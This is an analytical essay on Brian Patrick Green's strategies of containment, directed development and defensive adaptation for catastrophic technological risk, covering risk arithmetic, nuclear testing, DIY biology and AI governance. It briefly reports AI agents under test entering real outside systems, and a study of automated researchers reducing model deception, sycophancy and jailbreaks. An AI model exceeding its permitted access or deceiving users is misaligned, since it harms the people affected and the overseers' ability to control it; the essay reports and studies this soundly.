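# Brian Patrick Green's Three Strategies for Reducing Catastrophic Risk from Emerging Technologies

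## The paper and its argument about extinction

Brian Patrick Green, an American ethicist of technology, has proposed three strategies for dealing with inventions that could cause human extinction. Containment limits the research and development of risky technologies to science, technology and engineering (STE) professionals. Directed development steers technological work towards good uses of emerging technologies and away from risky ones. Defensive adaptation prepares society to respond to disasters and recover from them. Green proposed these strategies in *Emerging Technologies, Catastrophic Risk, and Ethics* (2016), a seven-page conference paper in which he also asks the professional societies of scientists and engineers to play key roles. An emerging technology here is one that is still in development and whose effects are still unsettled, such as synthetic biology, nanotechnology or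 artificial intelligence (AI).

Green presented the paper at a symposium run by IEEE, an international association of engineers. IEEE (2015) had called for contributions on the theme "Ethics & Innovation". The symposium took place in Vancouver on 13 and 14 May 2016, according to IEEE's (2016) proceedings record, and the paper was published on 8 September. Green is director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, part of Santa Clara University in California. He has a first degree in genetics and a doctorate in ethics and social theory from the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, according to the center's *Brian Green* page. Between the two degrees he taught school in the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons.

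Green's *Risk* (2017), an essay in his university's magazine, contains the definitions he works with. A global catastrophic risk threatens to devastate large areas of the Earth's surface, and an existential risk threatens the extinction of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk more broadly. His definition, quoted in Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential. The risk of humanity living forever under an unbreakable tyranny would therefore be existential by Bostrom's definition but not by Green's.

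Mitigation makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe before it happens, and adaptation prepares people to withstand and recover from one that happens anyway. Green's examples come from climate change, where renewable energy is a form of mitigation and flood control is a form of adaptation. Flood control can be expensive. For example, a dam across the Golden Gate to keep the rising sea out of San Francisco Bay would cost tens of billions of dollars. Containment and directed development are both forms of mitigation.

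### Finite benefits and an infinite loss

Green bases his strategies on the argument that many emerging technologies promise great but finite benefits while putting humanity at risk of extinction, which he considers an infinite loss. He concludes that society should develop these technologies with great care.

To get from the premises to the conclusion one needs a way of weighing a likely benefit against an unlikely loss. The usual tool is an equation that Green explains in a later article, *Six Approaches to Making Ethical Decisions in Cases of Uncertainty and Risk*, from November 2019. Risk equals probability times loss, or R = p(L). Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. Then

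1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

That is a serious cost but an ordinary one. A medicine that could save 50,000 lives would be worth the gamble on this way of counting. Now put an infinite loss in place of the 8 billion:

1/1,000,000 × ∞ = ∞.

If the probability of extinction is above zero, whether it is one in ten or one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite and outweighs every finite benefit. The medicine is therefore not worth using, however many people it would save.

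One reason to call extinction an infinite loss is that nobody is left to recover from it. Survivors of a war or a plague can rebuild, and over enough time later gains may make up for what they lost. The premise is also useful because it removes the need to estimate the chance that a technology which does not yet exist will destroy the world. Nobody can estimate that reliably, and Green himself observes in the 2019 article that each new technology is something like an experiment on society and the environment. Unfortunately, most of the argument's problems also come from this premise.

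### The Gambler's Principle and its rivals

The Gambler's Principle, an older rule, leads to a similar conclusion without using infinities. It forbids risking a loss one could not accept, however small the probability. Green traces it to two philosophers of technology, Hans Jonas and Michael Davis. Jonas ruled out any "va banque" game, an all-or-nothing bet, in human affairs. Davis wrote "don't bet more than you can afford to lose" in *Three Nuclear Disasters and a Hurricane* (2012), which he began after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

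Davis first asks whether society at its rational best would agree to suffer a harm in exchange for any plausible benefit. If it would refuse, then, all else equal, engineers should rule out every design that risks the harm, even if the probability is tiny. Green applies this rule to a nuclear power station, if one judges a meltdown unacceptable, and to self-replicating nanotechnology that might consume the world.

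The second step may not follow from the first. Hardly anyone would sell their life for any sum, yet most people will drive to work despite the small risk of dying on the way. Refusing a certain harm doesn't commit a person to refusing every small chance of it. The best answer is that the principle covers only the very worst harms. Green notes that it leaves car accidents and other average harms to other standards. This makes sense because society continues after a driver dies, whereas extinction would leave no society to bear the loss.

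Green also discusses five other principles. The Prevention Principle applies where the harm is certain, as with road accidents across a whole population, and seat belts are an example of it. The Precautionary Principle requires only a plausible scientific link between cause and harm, and most countries approve new medicines on that basis. Prudent Vigilance allows risky work to go ahead if it is continually reassessed, and a United States presidential commission took this approach to synthetic biology in 2010. Under the Polluter Pays Principle, people may take risks but must clean up afterwards. Green thinks growing technological power has made this principle obsolete in many cases, since some damage is planetary and irreversible. The Proactionary Principle is that the present is so bad that innovation should proceed quickly.

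Green endorses none of the six, but he writes that the most stringent standards are more likely to be justified in the riskiest situations, and that the Proactionary Principle works badly for existential risks. So he leans towards the gambler's side, at least on extinction.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

People once faced this decision during the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere and kill everything alive. The project went ahead, and Green treats this as an instance of the Proactionary Principle because the project's leaders feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

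That motive was gone by the first test in 1945. Seth Baum, a risk researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, points out in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) that Germany had already surrendered, and the remaining hope was to make Japan surrender without a long and bloody invasion. He adds that the physicists thought ignition exceptionally unlikely, though their technical report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Baum presents this as hesitation before the test, but the report is dated August 1946, a year after it.

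Both the infinite-loss argument and a strict Gambler's Principle would have stopped the test, since the physicists' doubt was small but not zero. Baum writes that physicists now understand with "very high confidence" why the atmosphere does not ignite, but that is still not certainty. A rule against any non-zero probability of igniting the atmosphere would therefore also have forbidden the 2,054 later test explosions he counts, whatever physicists had learned in the meantime. There were excellent reasons to object to many of those tests, but the risk of atmospheric ignition was not one of them.

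This doesn't show that the decision in 1945 was right, because a reckless bet can succeed. Someone who wanted only great care, which is all that Green's paper demands, could say that the physicists should have done the further work before the explosion rather than after it, and that the harm from waiting would have been finite. But that harm would have included lives lost as the war continued, which is hard to dismiss, and "great care" does not settle how long to wait.

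### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The worst difficulty arises when doing nothing is also dangerous. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across a wide range of subjects, with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, both options have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them, even though going without the AGI is more likely to end in extinction. The Gambler's Principle has the same problem. Green describes it as a rule for risks that one can accept or decline, and Davis attaches the condition "all else equal", so neither version helps someone who faces a risk of extinction whatever they choose.

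Worse for Green's purposes, by this arithmetic a precaution that makes extinction less likely, but still possible, does not reduce the expected loss. If strict laboratory rules cut the chance of extinction from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the expected loss would still be infinite. Two of his three strategies consist of mitigation, which by the same calculation would achieve nothing unless it brought the probability to zero.

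If losing humanity is an infinite loss, saving it must be an infinite benefit, and a system for deflecting large asteroids has some chance of saving it. The first premise therefore can't hold for every technology. Green could reply that he never claimed it did, since he refers in the abstract to "numerous" emerging technologies, and directed development leaves room for favouring the protective ones, much as Bostrom's "differential technological development" does. This reply works for a technology that is only protective. It works less well for one that might either destroy humanity or rescue it, because its possible harm and possible benefit are both infinite.

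Green's conclusion also does not match his argument. Taken strictly, both an infinite expected loss and the Gambler's Principle are reasons to ban a technology, but Green asks for professionals to develop it carefully and towards good uses. Either he does not mean the infinity to be used in a calculation, or he does not draw the conclusion that follows from it.

One of two possible repairs is to drop the multiplication and choose whichever option makes extinction least likely, considering other benefits only to break ties. This rule ranks Baum's two options correctly and gives precautions the weight they deserve. But it lets the smallest difference in the probability of extinction override everything else, so we would have to give up a cure for cancer to lower that probability by one in a trillion.

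The other repair treats the loss as finite but very large. Suppose extinction would mean the loss of 100 trillion lives, including those of people who would otherwise live in the future (the number is only for illustration). A one-in-a-million risk of extinction is then an expected loss of 100 million lives. If precautions reduce the risk to one in a billion, the expected loss falls to 100,000. A technology that could save a million lives would then be worth having only with the precautions, which is very close to what Green asks for in his conclusion. But this repair requires somebody to choose the number. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the original risk is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and the same technology would be worth having without precautions. How much care Green can demand therefore depends on how much future generations count, a question he could leave open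 by calling the loss infinite.

This second repair seems the better reading of the paper. It drops the claim that any probability above zero is too high, but Green's strategies do not depend on that claim.

Baum's own treatment shows how the finite approach works in practice. In what he calls a "great downside dilemma", society must choose whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded but could destroy civilisation if it failed. He compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which most people would refuse but someone sick and penniless might consider. In one of his examples, an AGI has an even chance of killing everyone or of doubling the population with no fall in the quality of life, so the expected population is the same whether or not it is launched. If the odds shift to 51% for doubling and 49% for death, launching it raises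 the expected population by 2%. Baum asks whether humanity would really prefer to launch it at those odds, and leaves the question open. Most readers will feel that the answer is no, and Green is probably trying to capture that feeling with "infinite loss".

In another case Baum comes close to Green's position. Aircraft or balloons could cool the planet by spreading particles in the stratosphere, but the particles fall out within five to ten years, so someone would have to keep replacing them for as long as the warming lasted. If a war or a pandemic interrupted the work, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already coping with that disaster. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1% to 1% for the chance of nuclear war in any given year. At the upper figure, the chance of at least one war in 300 years is about 95%. He thinks civilisation could plausibly survive ordinary warming but not the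 sudden rebound. If so, it may be best not to use the technology, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption. But he gives no general rule, since the right choice depends on the details of each technology and on how bad life would be without it.

### What Green says about AI

The abstract of the 2016 paper names no particular technology, so Green's view of AI has to come from his other writings. In *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk*, Green (2015) listed AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology among the new dangers. In *Risk*, he expected at least ten human-made sources of global catastrophic risk in the near future, including AI. In *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, Green (2017) included AI among the technologies that threaten extinction.

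In *Risk*, Green grants that AI may help people to evaluate dangers and find solutions, but he dismisses as "mere mythology" the idea of an intelligence explosion that ends in a god-like AI saving everyone. He writes that humanity has more need of a revolution in its own behaviour. The dismissal matters for the infinite-loss argument, which assumes that a technology's benefits are finite. An AI that could rescue humanity from every other threat would be the clearest exception. To rule it out, Green would need to show that such a rescue is impossible, not just that people have exaggerated it.

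In comments to TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, the best known of which was public by November 2024, Green separated risks that come from AI itself from risks that come from people using it. He saw no clear way at present for an AI to gain a will of its own and attack humankind, and thought it far more likely that people would use AI for existentially dangerous ends, such as deadlier biological weapons or hair-trigger nuclear arsenals. He also said that AI-made content already poses an existential risk by holding people's attention and keeping them from noticing important issues. This stretches the term well past his own definition, since distraction could lead to extinction only through some other disaster.

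The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale technological risks, has a page titled *Brian Green* on which Green describes four paths in his work on AI existential safety. He works directly on problems of AI risk and possible solutions. He trains AI practitioners, and the people who teach them, in practical ethics. He pursues adaptation through refuges on and off the Earth. He also works with cultural institutions such as the Vatican, which he thinks need to learn more about the good and harm AI could do.

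## Confining risky research to professionals

Containment, the first of Green's strategies, reserves risky work for professionals. A ban would stop the professionals too, and secrecy would hide what they found. Slowing research would change its pace, whereas a contained field could move as fast as its members liked. (The word has nothing to do here with locking an AI system inside a computer.)

Containment and secrecy are harder to separate in practice. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, warn that public information on engineering deadly viruses can serve as an instruction manual. Keeping amateurs out of laboratories would do little to contain the risk if the field published all its methods.

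The strategy reduces risk only if giving fewer people access leads to fewer accidents and attacks. It also requires that professionals are more competent than the public and easier to hold to account, and that everyone else can be kept out.

### How much smaller numbers help

In *Ethics Is More Important than Technology* (2020), Green quotes the old Latin maxim that abuse does not take away use, but argues, citing his 2016 paper, that it suits smaller technologies than some we now have. The maxim works for knives, which nobody thinks should be restricted to professional cooks even though people rob and kill with them. A single misuse of an extinction-level technology could kill everyone, rather than the few people a murderer kills with a knife.

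When one misuse is enough, the number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose, and that these chances are independent. If p is that chance and n is the number of people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a thousand people this comes to about 0.1%, and with a million people it is about 63%. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

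The formula treats everyone as equally dangerous, but professionals have better equipment and handle more dangerous material. Baum and Wilson mention SARS infections from laboratories in 2003, and foot-and-mouth disease that apparently escaped through a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007. They also describe a strain of H5N1 bird flu that scientists had altered to spread through the air but that never left the laboratory. The natural virus had killed 60% of the people with reported infections.

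Deliberate attacks can also come from insiders. Baum and Wilson cite the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 as evidence that individuals will use biological weapons. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If each of a thousand professionals had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the risk of a catastrophe that year would again be 63%.

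So containment removes the risk from amateurs but not the risk from professionals. It adds little when a technology is so difficult that only experts can use it, because amateurs then pose almost no risk. It would add most when a technology has become cheap and easy to use, but containment is also hardest to enforce then.

### Biology outside the laboratory

Biotechnology is becoming cheap and easy to use. When Baum and Wilson wrote, anyone could order custom DNA online for several thousand dollars, or buy a machine to print it. Amateurs now practise "DIY biology" in garages and community laboratories. Brookings, an American research institute, counts around 60 groups in Europe, 22 in Asia and 16 in Latin America. It also counts about 12 active spaces in Canada, with more than 2,500 members. It reports that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training in safety and ethics.

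How worrying amateur research is depends on what the amateurs can do and how they behave. Kuiken argued in *The Scientist* that much of the alarm was overblown because critics overestimated the amateurs' abilities and underestimated their ethics. The point about abilities is more likely to be out of date.

Sundaram (2023), who interviewed members of these laboratories, gives some support to the point about ethics in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. Many laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics. Other practices include interviewing applicants and requiring people to work in pairs or groups. In 2020 the community published its own biosafety handbook, and national biosafety law applies to all the laboratories. Sundaram accepts that some amateurs work entirely alone, and adds that they tend to get the most attention.

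A government could easily enforce a professionals-only rule against a community laboratory with a website and a membership list, but enforcing it against one person working alone in a garage would be much harder. The rule might therefore close the places where amateurs learn safe habits in front of other people, and miss the loners it most needed to reach.

It is also unclear whom such a rule would exclude. Kuiken notes that DIY biologists range from scientists with doctorates to people with little professional training, and it is not obvious whether a scientist still counts as a professional when working in a community laboratory on a Saturday. In a 2017 lecture at Santa Clara University, the bioethicist Mildred Cho asked whether DIY biologists have any duties that come with their role, and what such duties rest on for professionals. A more workable policy would probably focus less on sorting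 people and more on controlling dangerous ingredients, for instance by requiring DNA sellers to check what their customers order.

### Professional societies and ethical capacity

Containment depends on ethical capacity, which here means the ability and willingness of the people doing the work to judge it and to refuse some of it. Once everyone else is shut out, safety rests largely on the judgement of those who remain. However, Green does not make building ethical capacity one of his three strategies.

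Green (2014), in *Are science, technology, and engineering now the most important subjects for ethics?*, had already argued that scientists, technologists and engineers need to study ethics "with great diligence" and practise it in their lives, because their work has dramatically expanded human power. He also noted that many engineering societies already commit to putting the public's "health, safety, and welfare" first. The "key roles" he gives professional societies in 2016 cover all three strategies, but their natural role in containment would be to teach ethics and hold members to it. Green does some of this teaching himself, since training AI practitioners is one of the paths he describes on the Future of Life Institute's page.

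A professional society can write a code of conduct, run courses and expel members who break the rules. Expulsion is a serious threat when people need a licence to work, as doctors do. But anyone can write software or train an AI model without joining a society, so an expelled programmer can keep working. A society also cannot overrule an employer or a government.

Sundaram finds that most existing codes focus on internal matters such as plagiarism, discrimination and the consent of research subjects, and thinks they should add global responsibility. She also reports criticism of several British societies for not being open about their financial dealings with the fossil fuel and arms industries. Training also has limits, because a doctoral student may learn to worry about a project's effects, but the supervisor usually chooses the project and controls the money.

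The best-known case of scientists governing themselves is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. They matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and their recommendations became the basis of much American regulation. The scientists dealt well with accidents in their own laboratories, but Sundaram notes that only one bioethicist attended alongside some 150 molecular biologists, and that the agenda left out biological warfare.

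Green tells a similar story in his 2020 article about a conversation with AI researchers. They were discussing an imaginary program that could read as well as a clever high school student, and whether its makers should release it freely. The researchers thought of the time it would save on email. Green suggested that a government could use it to monitor communications and build a totalitarian state. The researchers answered that this would be illegal. When he mentioned other countries, they said that was beyond their control.

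Green calls technologists the "first and best line of defense" because they understand a technology and are present while it is being developed. Yet the researchers in his story refused that role. Green responds that if technologists will not govern themselves, the rest of society must regulate them. This is sensible, but it means containment needs outside regulators as well as ethical professionals.

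### The tests in the Marshall Islands

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Access to the technology was very tightly restricted, and experts were in charge. In 1954 they set off Castle Bravo, the largest American nuclear explosion. Its yield was 200% higher than expected, according to IPPNW, an international physicians' organisation that opposes nuclear weapons. Fallout spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres and reached several inhabited islands, and many islanders suffered acute radiation sickness.

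That May, Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to the tests in their area, but testing continued for another four years. The petition is included in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. Another account from the National Security Archive describes orders to discuss a project's findings only with people who had a "need to know". The people of Rongelap, one of the worst-hit atolls, went home in 1957. They left again in 1985, after reports in their language showed that the atoll was still contaminated.

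Experts from the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout might account for up to 1.6% of cancers among Marshall Islands residents alive between 1948 and 1970. The Nuclear Museum reports that this is about 170 cases. On Rongelap, the projected share was 55%. Simon found in *The NCI Studies on Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks* that 20 of the nuclear tests left measurable fallout on inhabited atolls.

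Makhijani (2025), in *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands*, objects that the whole country was affected, while the US government recognises only three atolls for cancer screening. Even at Majuro, officially a "very low exposure" atoll, gamma radiation soon after the 1954 tests was tens of times the background level and peaked at 300 times. Fallout decays quickly, so these readings don't necessarily mean a large total dose, but they do suggest that three atolls are too few.

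Green, who saw the effects of nuclear testing on his friends in the Marshall Islands, blames "scientific and military recklessness". Better physics might have prevented the error about Castle Bravo's yield, but it would not have changed the decision to test near inhabited atolls or to continue after the islanders petitioned against it. The experts answered to their own government, and the islanders had no power over either. More ethics training might have produced more objectors, but a physicist who resigned would probably not have stopped the tests.

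It was right to limit access to hydrogen bombs, and none of this is a reason to widen it. But the people who bear a risk also need some way to stop the work that creates it, and restricting that work to professionals does not by itself give them one.

### Weights, chips and borrowed expertise

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Once a developer publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies and can no longer contain the model. If the weights stay on the developer's computers, the public can still use the model, but the developer can refuse requests and close accounts.

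In January 2025 the United States issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of some advanced models. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes these as closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights. The government soon decided not to enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

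The same November rule tightened controls on AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

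The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, and linked data centres count together. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already supply this much must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical objects that can't be copied by downloading. But the rule restricts access by where a customer has its headquarters, not by whether its staff are professionals, so it is not quite containment in Green's sense. An expert laboratory in Beijing may lose access to chips that an untrained hobbyist in Ohio can still get. The rule also does little about models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

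AI can weaken the containment of other technologies too. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, reported the concern that making biology easier to engineer could "deskill" it, so that people with less training could misuse it. A capable AI model adds to this concern because it can explain a procedure and suggest why an experiment failed, help that a beginner once needed from a supervisor. An amateur can now get some of a professional's knowledge without the safety training that used to come with it. Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, concludes that combining AI with synthetic biology significantly increases biological risks.

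Professionals can also lose control of their own systems. In 2026, AI agents being tested at leading laboratories entered real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes such incidents involving Anthropic's own models. Fewer laboratories might mean fewer such incidents, but these happened at the kind of organisation that would remain in charge under containment.

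### Who would hold the power

If containment of AI succeeded, a few firms and governments would control a technology that everyone else had come to need. Green recognised the general danger in his 2015 essay on Pope Francis's encyclical, where he wrote that technology makes "a few decision-making humans" extremely powerful and that most of us are more likely to be subject to that power than to use it. Containment would further reduce the number of people making the decisions.

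Those people may also want different things from everyone else. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, argues that an influential approach in the field does not represent the preferences of people in general, and suggests a more democratic one.

Enforcement could also concentrate power. If anyone with cheap equipment can do the damage, restricting the work to professionals would require monitoring everyone. Sundaram discusses Bostrom's idea that a world vulnerable to such technologies might need much stronger surveillance and global government, which he concedes may not be desirable overall. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2017) looks for ways to reduce risk without the dangers of centralised "solutions", and treats trustworthy computer security as a precondition.

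Open access can also harm people who never agreed to it. If somebody released Green's imaginary reading program, ordinary users would save time on their email, but a dictatorship could use the program to read everyone's messages. People killed by a pandemic that began in an amateur's garage would have had no more say in the research than the islanders had in Castle Bravo. Even Megan Palmer, who argues for very wide access in LSE Business Review's *We must build a world where everyone, everywhere, can build with biology* (2021), calls misuse "a key challenge".

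For something like the airborne flu strain, a few laboratories are clearly better than many, as long as outsiders can inspect them and shut them down. General-purpose AI is a harder case, because the model that could help someone make a virus also does ordinary office work. Keeping it from the public would sacrifice many benefits and give its owners power over much more than viruses. A narrower form of containment would let the public use the most capable models while developers kept the weights and refused dangerous requests. That would preserve most of the benefits, but a few companies would still decide which requests are dangerous.

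## Directing technology towards good uses

Containment does not specify what the professionals should build. Green's second strategy, directed development, would steer their work towards good uses of a technology and away from risky ones.

Directing technology towards good uses could mean three things. A society could choose which technologies to develop, for instance by funding research on vaccines but not on new nerve agents. It could choose the order in which technologies arrive, so that a vaccine is ready before anyone can make the virus it protects against. Or it could leave development alone and regulate how people use the finished product, as traffic laws do with cars.

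The word "uses", from the abstract of Green's 2016 paper, suggests the last of these. But laws against misuse work largely by punishing offenders, which does not help if the first offence kills everyone. To prevent the dangers Green has in mind, a society would have to act earlier, by choosing what to develop and in what order.

### Bostrom's idea and the Church's

Green explains the strategy further in his 2017 article on the Catholic Church and technology. Citing the 2016 paper, he writes that we need to direct technological developments "towards good and away from evil". Sometimes this means resisting a technology, such as a weapon or something that contributes to climate change, and sometimes it means vigorously pursuing technologies that improve health, education or public safety. He identifies this with Bostrom's "differential technological development", and adds that Catholic teaching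 has contained the idea for centuries.

Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks* because he doubted that bans could work. He argued that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology that could make a lot of money. For something like a self-replicating robot, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. So he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

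The philosopher Anders Sandberg puts even more weight on timing. In *Differential Technology Development*, he imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. They would still have sailed across the Atlantic, but without causing massive pandemics in the Americas.

Green's claim about Catholic teaching is only partly right. His evidence includes monks who built mills and drained swamps, and the Vatican's condemnation of the atomic bomb the day after Hiroshima. This shows that the Church judged technologies as good or bad, but hardly any of it concerns the order in which they should be developed. The pace of development has become a papal concern more recently. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, a formal papal letter, on AI. According to the Miami Herald, he used it to urge governments to slow AI development.

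### Whether the strategy means slowing research

Green's abstract does not mention a pause, a moratorium or a slowdown. But when funders steer money and researchers from one field to another, the first field usually progresses more slowly, even without a ban. Green's 2017 article goes further, since resisting a weapon means trying to delay or stop it. So the strategy includes slowing some technologies, but not research in general.

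Green has since commented on slowing AI. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a post about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors. Christian reports in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI* that Green commended the company's call to rein in the technology. The remarks she quotes are mostly about the danger. Green warned of "values lock-in", in which a system passes on the values it has when it begins to improve itself to every later version, and humans may no longer be able to change them. He said it was very important to get self-improvement right, but he does not ask for a pause himself in any of the quoted remarks.

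Green's own centre posted a notice of a similar news story, *Catholic Expert Backs Anthropic's Call to Slow Advanced AI Development*, so the description is probably fair. But the call was milder than the headlines. In the passage quoted by the writer Robin Sloan, Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have "the option" to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, which someone can support without wanting a slowdown now.

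Two of Green's other comments from 2026 also concern speed. In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, he said that start-ups' constant need to release products quickly tends to "short circuit" ethical thinking. In the Decode39 interview *Man and AI?*, he said that humanity will eventually destroy itself unless its ethics develop faster than its destructive capabilities. This resembles Bostrom's idea, with ethics in place of protective technology. Humanity could meet this condition either by improving people's ethics or by slowing the development of weapons, and Green has said much more about improving ethics.

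### Solar panels and crossbows

The strategy works best where the good and bad options are easy to tell apart, as with energy. In *Risk*, Green gives renewable energy as an example of solving a technological problem with better technology, since sun, wind and geothermal power can replace coal and oil.

Sandberg calls this a "substitute technology", one that provides the same benefit with less risk. He also describes how solar power became competitive. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After n doublings the price is therefore

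0.8ⁿ × the original price,

and after ten doublings it is about 11% of what it was. Early buyers paid a lot for their electricity, but their purchases helped to make panels cheap for everyone else. Once the clean option is also the cheap one, many people will switch without a ban.

Energy is an unusually easy case. A coal plant warms the planet through its normal operation, whatever its owner intends, so nobody has to guess who might misuse it. Partial success is also worth having, because a world with a few remaining coal plants would still avoid most of the warming, while one with a few remaining stocks of an extinction-level virus would be much less safe. Nuclear fusion is a more awkward energy technology. Green hopes for controlled fusion, but notes that fusion also powered the most devastating bombs tested in the Marshall Islands.

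His other historical example is the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of Church leaders that tried in 1139 to ban the use of the crossbow against fellow Christians. This was a rule about use, since it left people free to make crossbows and to shoot non-Christians with them. Green concedes that the ban "obviously failed", but says that the idea of banning certain weapons survived and became part of international treaties, such as those covering poison bullets, chemical and biological weapons, and blinding lasers.

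Some of those treaties worked better than the council's ban on crossbows, and Sandberg's survey of past bans helps to explain why. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when people have strong reasons to get it, and when many parties are involved. Crossbows were hard to ban because making one took only a workshop and every army had a reason to want one.

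Blinding lasers were a much better candidate. Countries agreed to prohibit them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has remained low, though armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get around the rule. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. Some states have acquired and used them despite the treaties, but Sandberg thinks they could be far more widespread. None of the bans he examined was fully effective.

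People disagree about how much that matters. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of partial bans. The locks on Nielsen's house won't stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from them. A partial ban on a weapon that kills thousands will clearly save lives. A partial ban on a weapon that could kill everyone may only buy time, which would be inadequate by itself, but it can still be useful as part of a plan to get a defence ready first.

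### When one system serves both ends

AI is much harder than energy to sort into good and bad technologies. In *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Green (2018) calls it a "general purpose technology" and notes that people have compared it to electricity or fire. He gives the example of an underwater drone in Australia that recognises crown-of-thorns starfish, which damage the Great Barrier Reef, and kills them by injection. He writes that such a drone could target other creatures, even humans, with some changes to its software. AI makes people more effective at whatever they choose to do with it, and when the same machine can be used for good or harm, nobody can promote a good technology and resist a separate bad one.

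Sandberg accepts that his approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. But he thinks it still makes sense to consider the order of developments within AI. Powerful systems would probably be disastrous if they arrived before anyone knew how to make them safe, so safety methods should come first. The two ways to achieve this are to speed up safety work and to hold back work that makes AI more powerful.

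In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a way to speed up the safety work by using AI systems as researchers. The systems worked on ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). These automated researchers proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a test the automated researchers had not trained for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not help.

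This is strong evidence that safety work can go faster, at least on failures that people already know how to measure. A good score on a deception test doesn't rule out deception that nobody has thought to test for. The experiment also doesn't show whether safety will advance faster than capability, because a system that can improve safety scores can presumably improve capability scores too.

Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI is 20 months away and a reliable way to make it safe is 24 months away. If only safety work goes 25% faster, it will take 24 ÷ 1.25 = 19.2 months and finish just in time. If automated researchers speed up both kinds of work by 25%, powerful AI will arrive in 16 months, and the safety method will be more than three months late. But if capability work slows to 80% of its present pace, powerful AI will take 25 months, and the safety method will be ready a month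 early even if safety work does not speed up.

Safety research can also advance capability. A model that deceives its users less is a better product, so a developer may sell it more widely and spend the income on building a more powerful one. This is a poor reason to leave models deceptive, but safety funding won't always help safety advance faster than capability.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes the other approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the United States in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems people already use. If so, it would direct development away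 from risky uses, but it would also give up many good ones.

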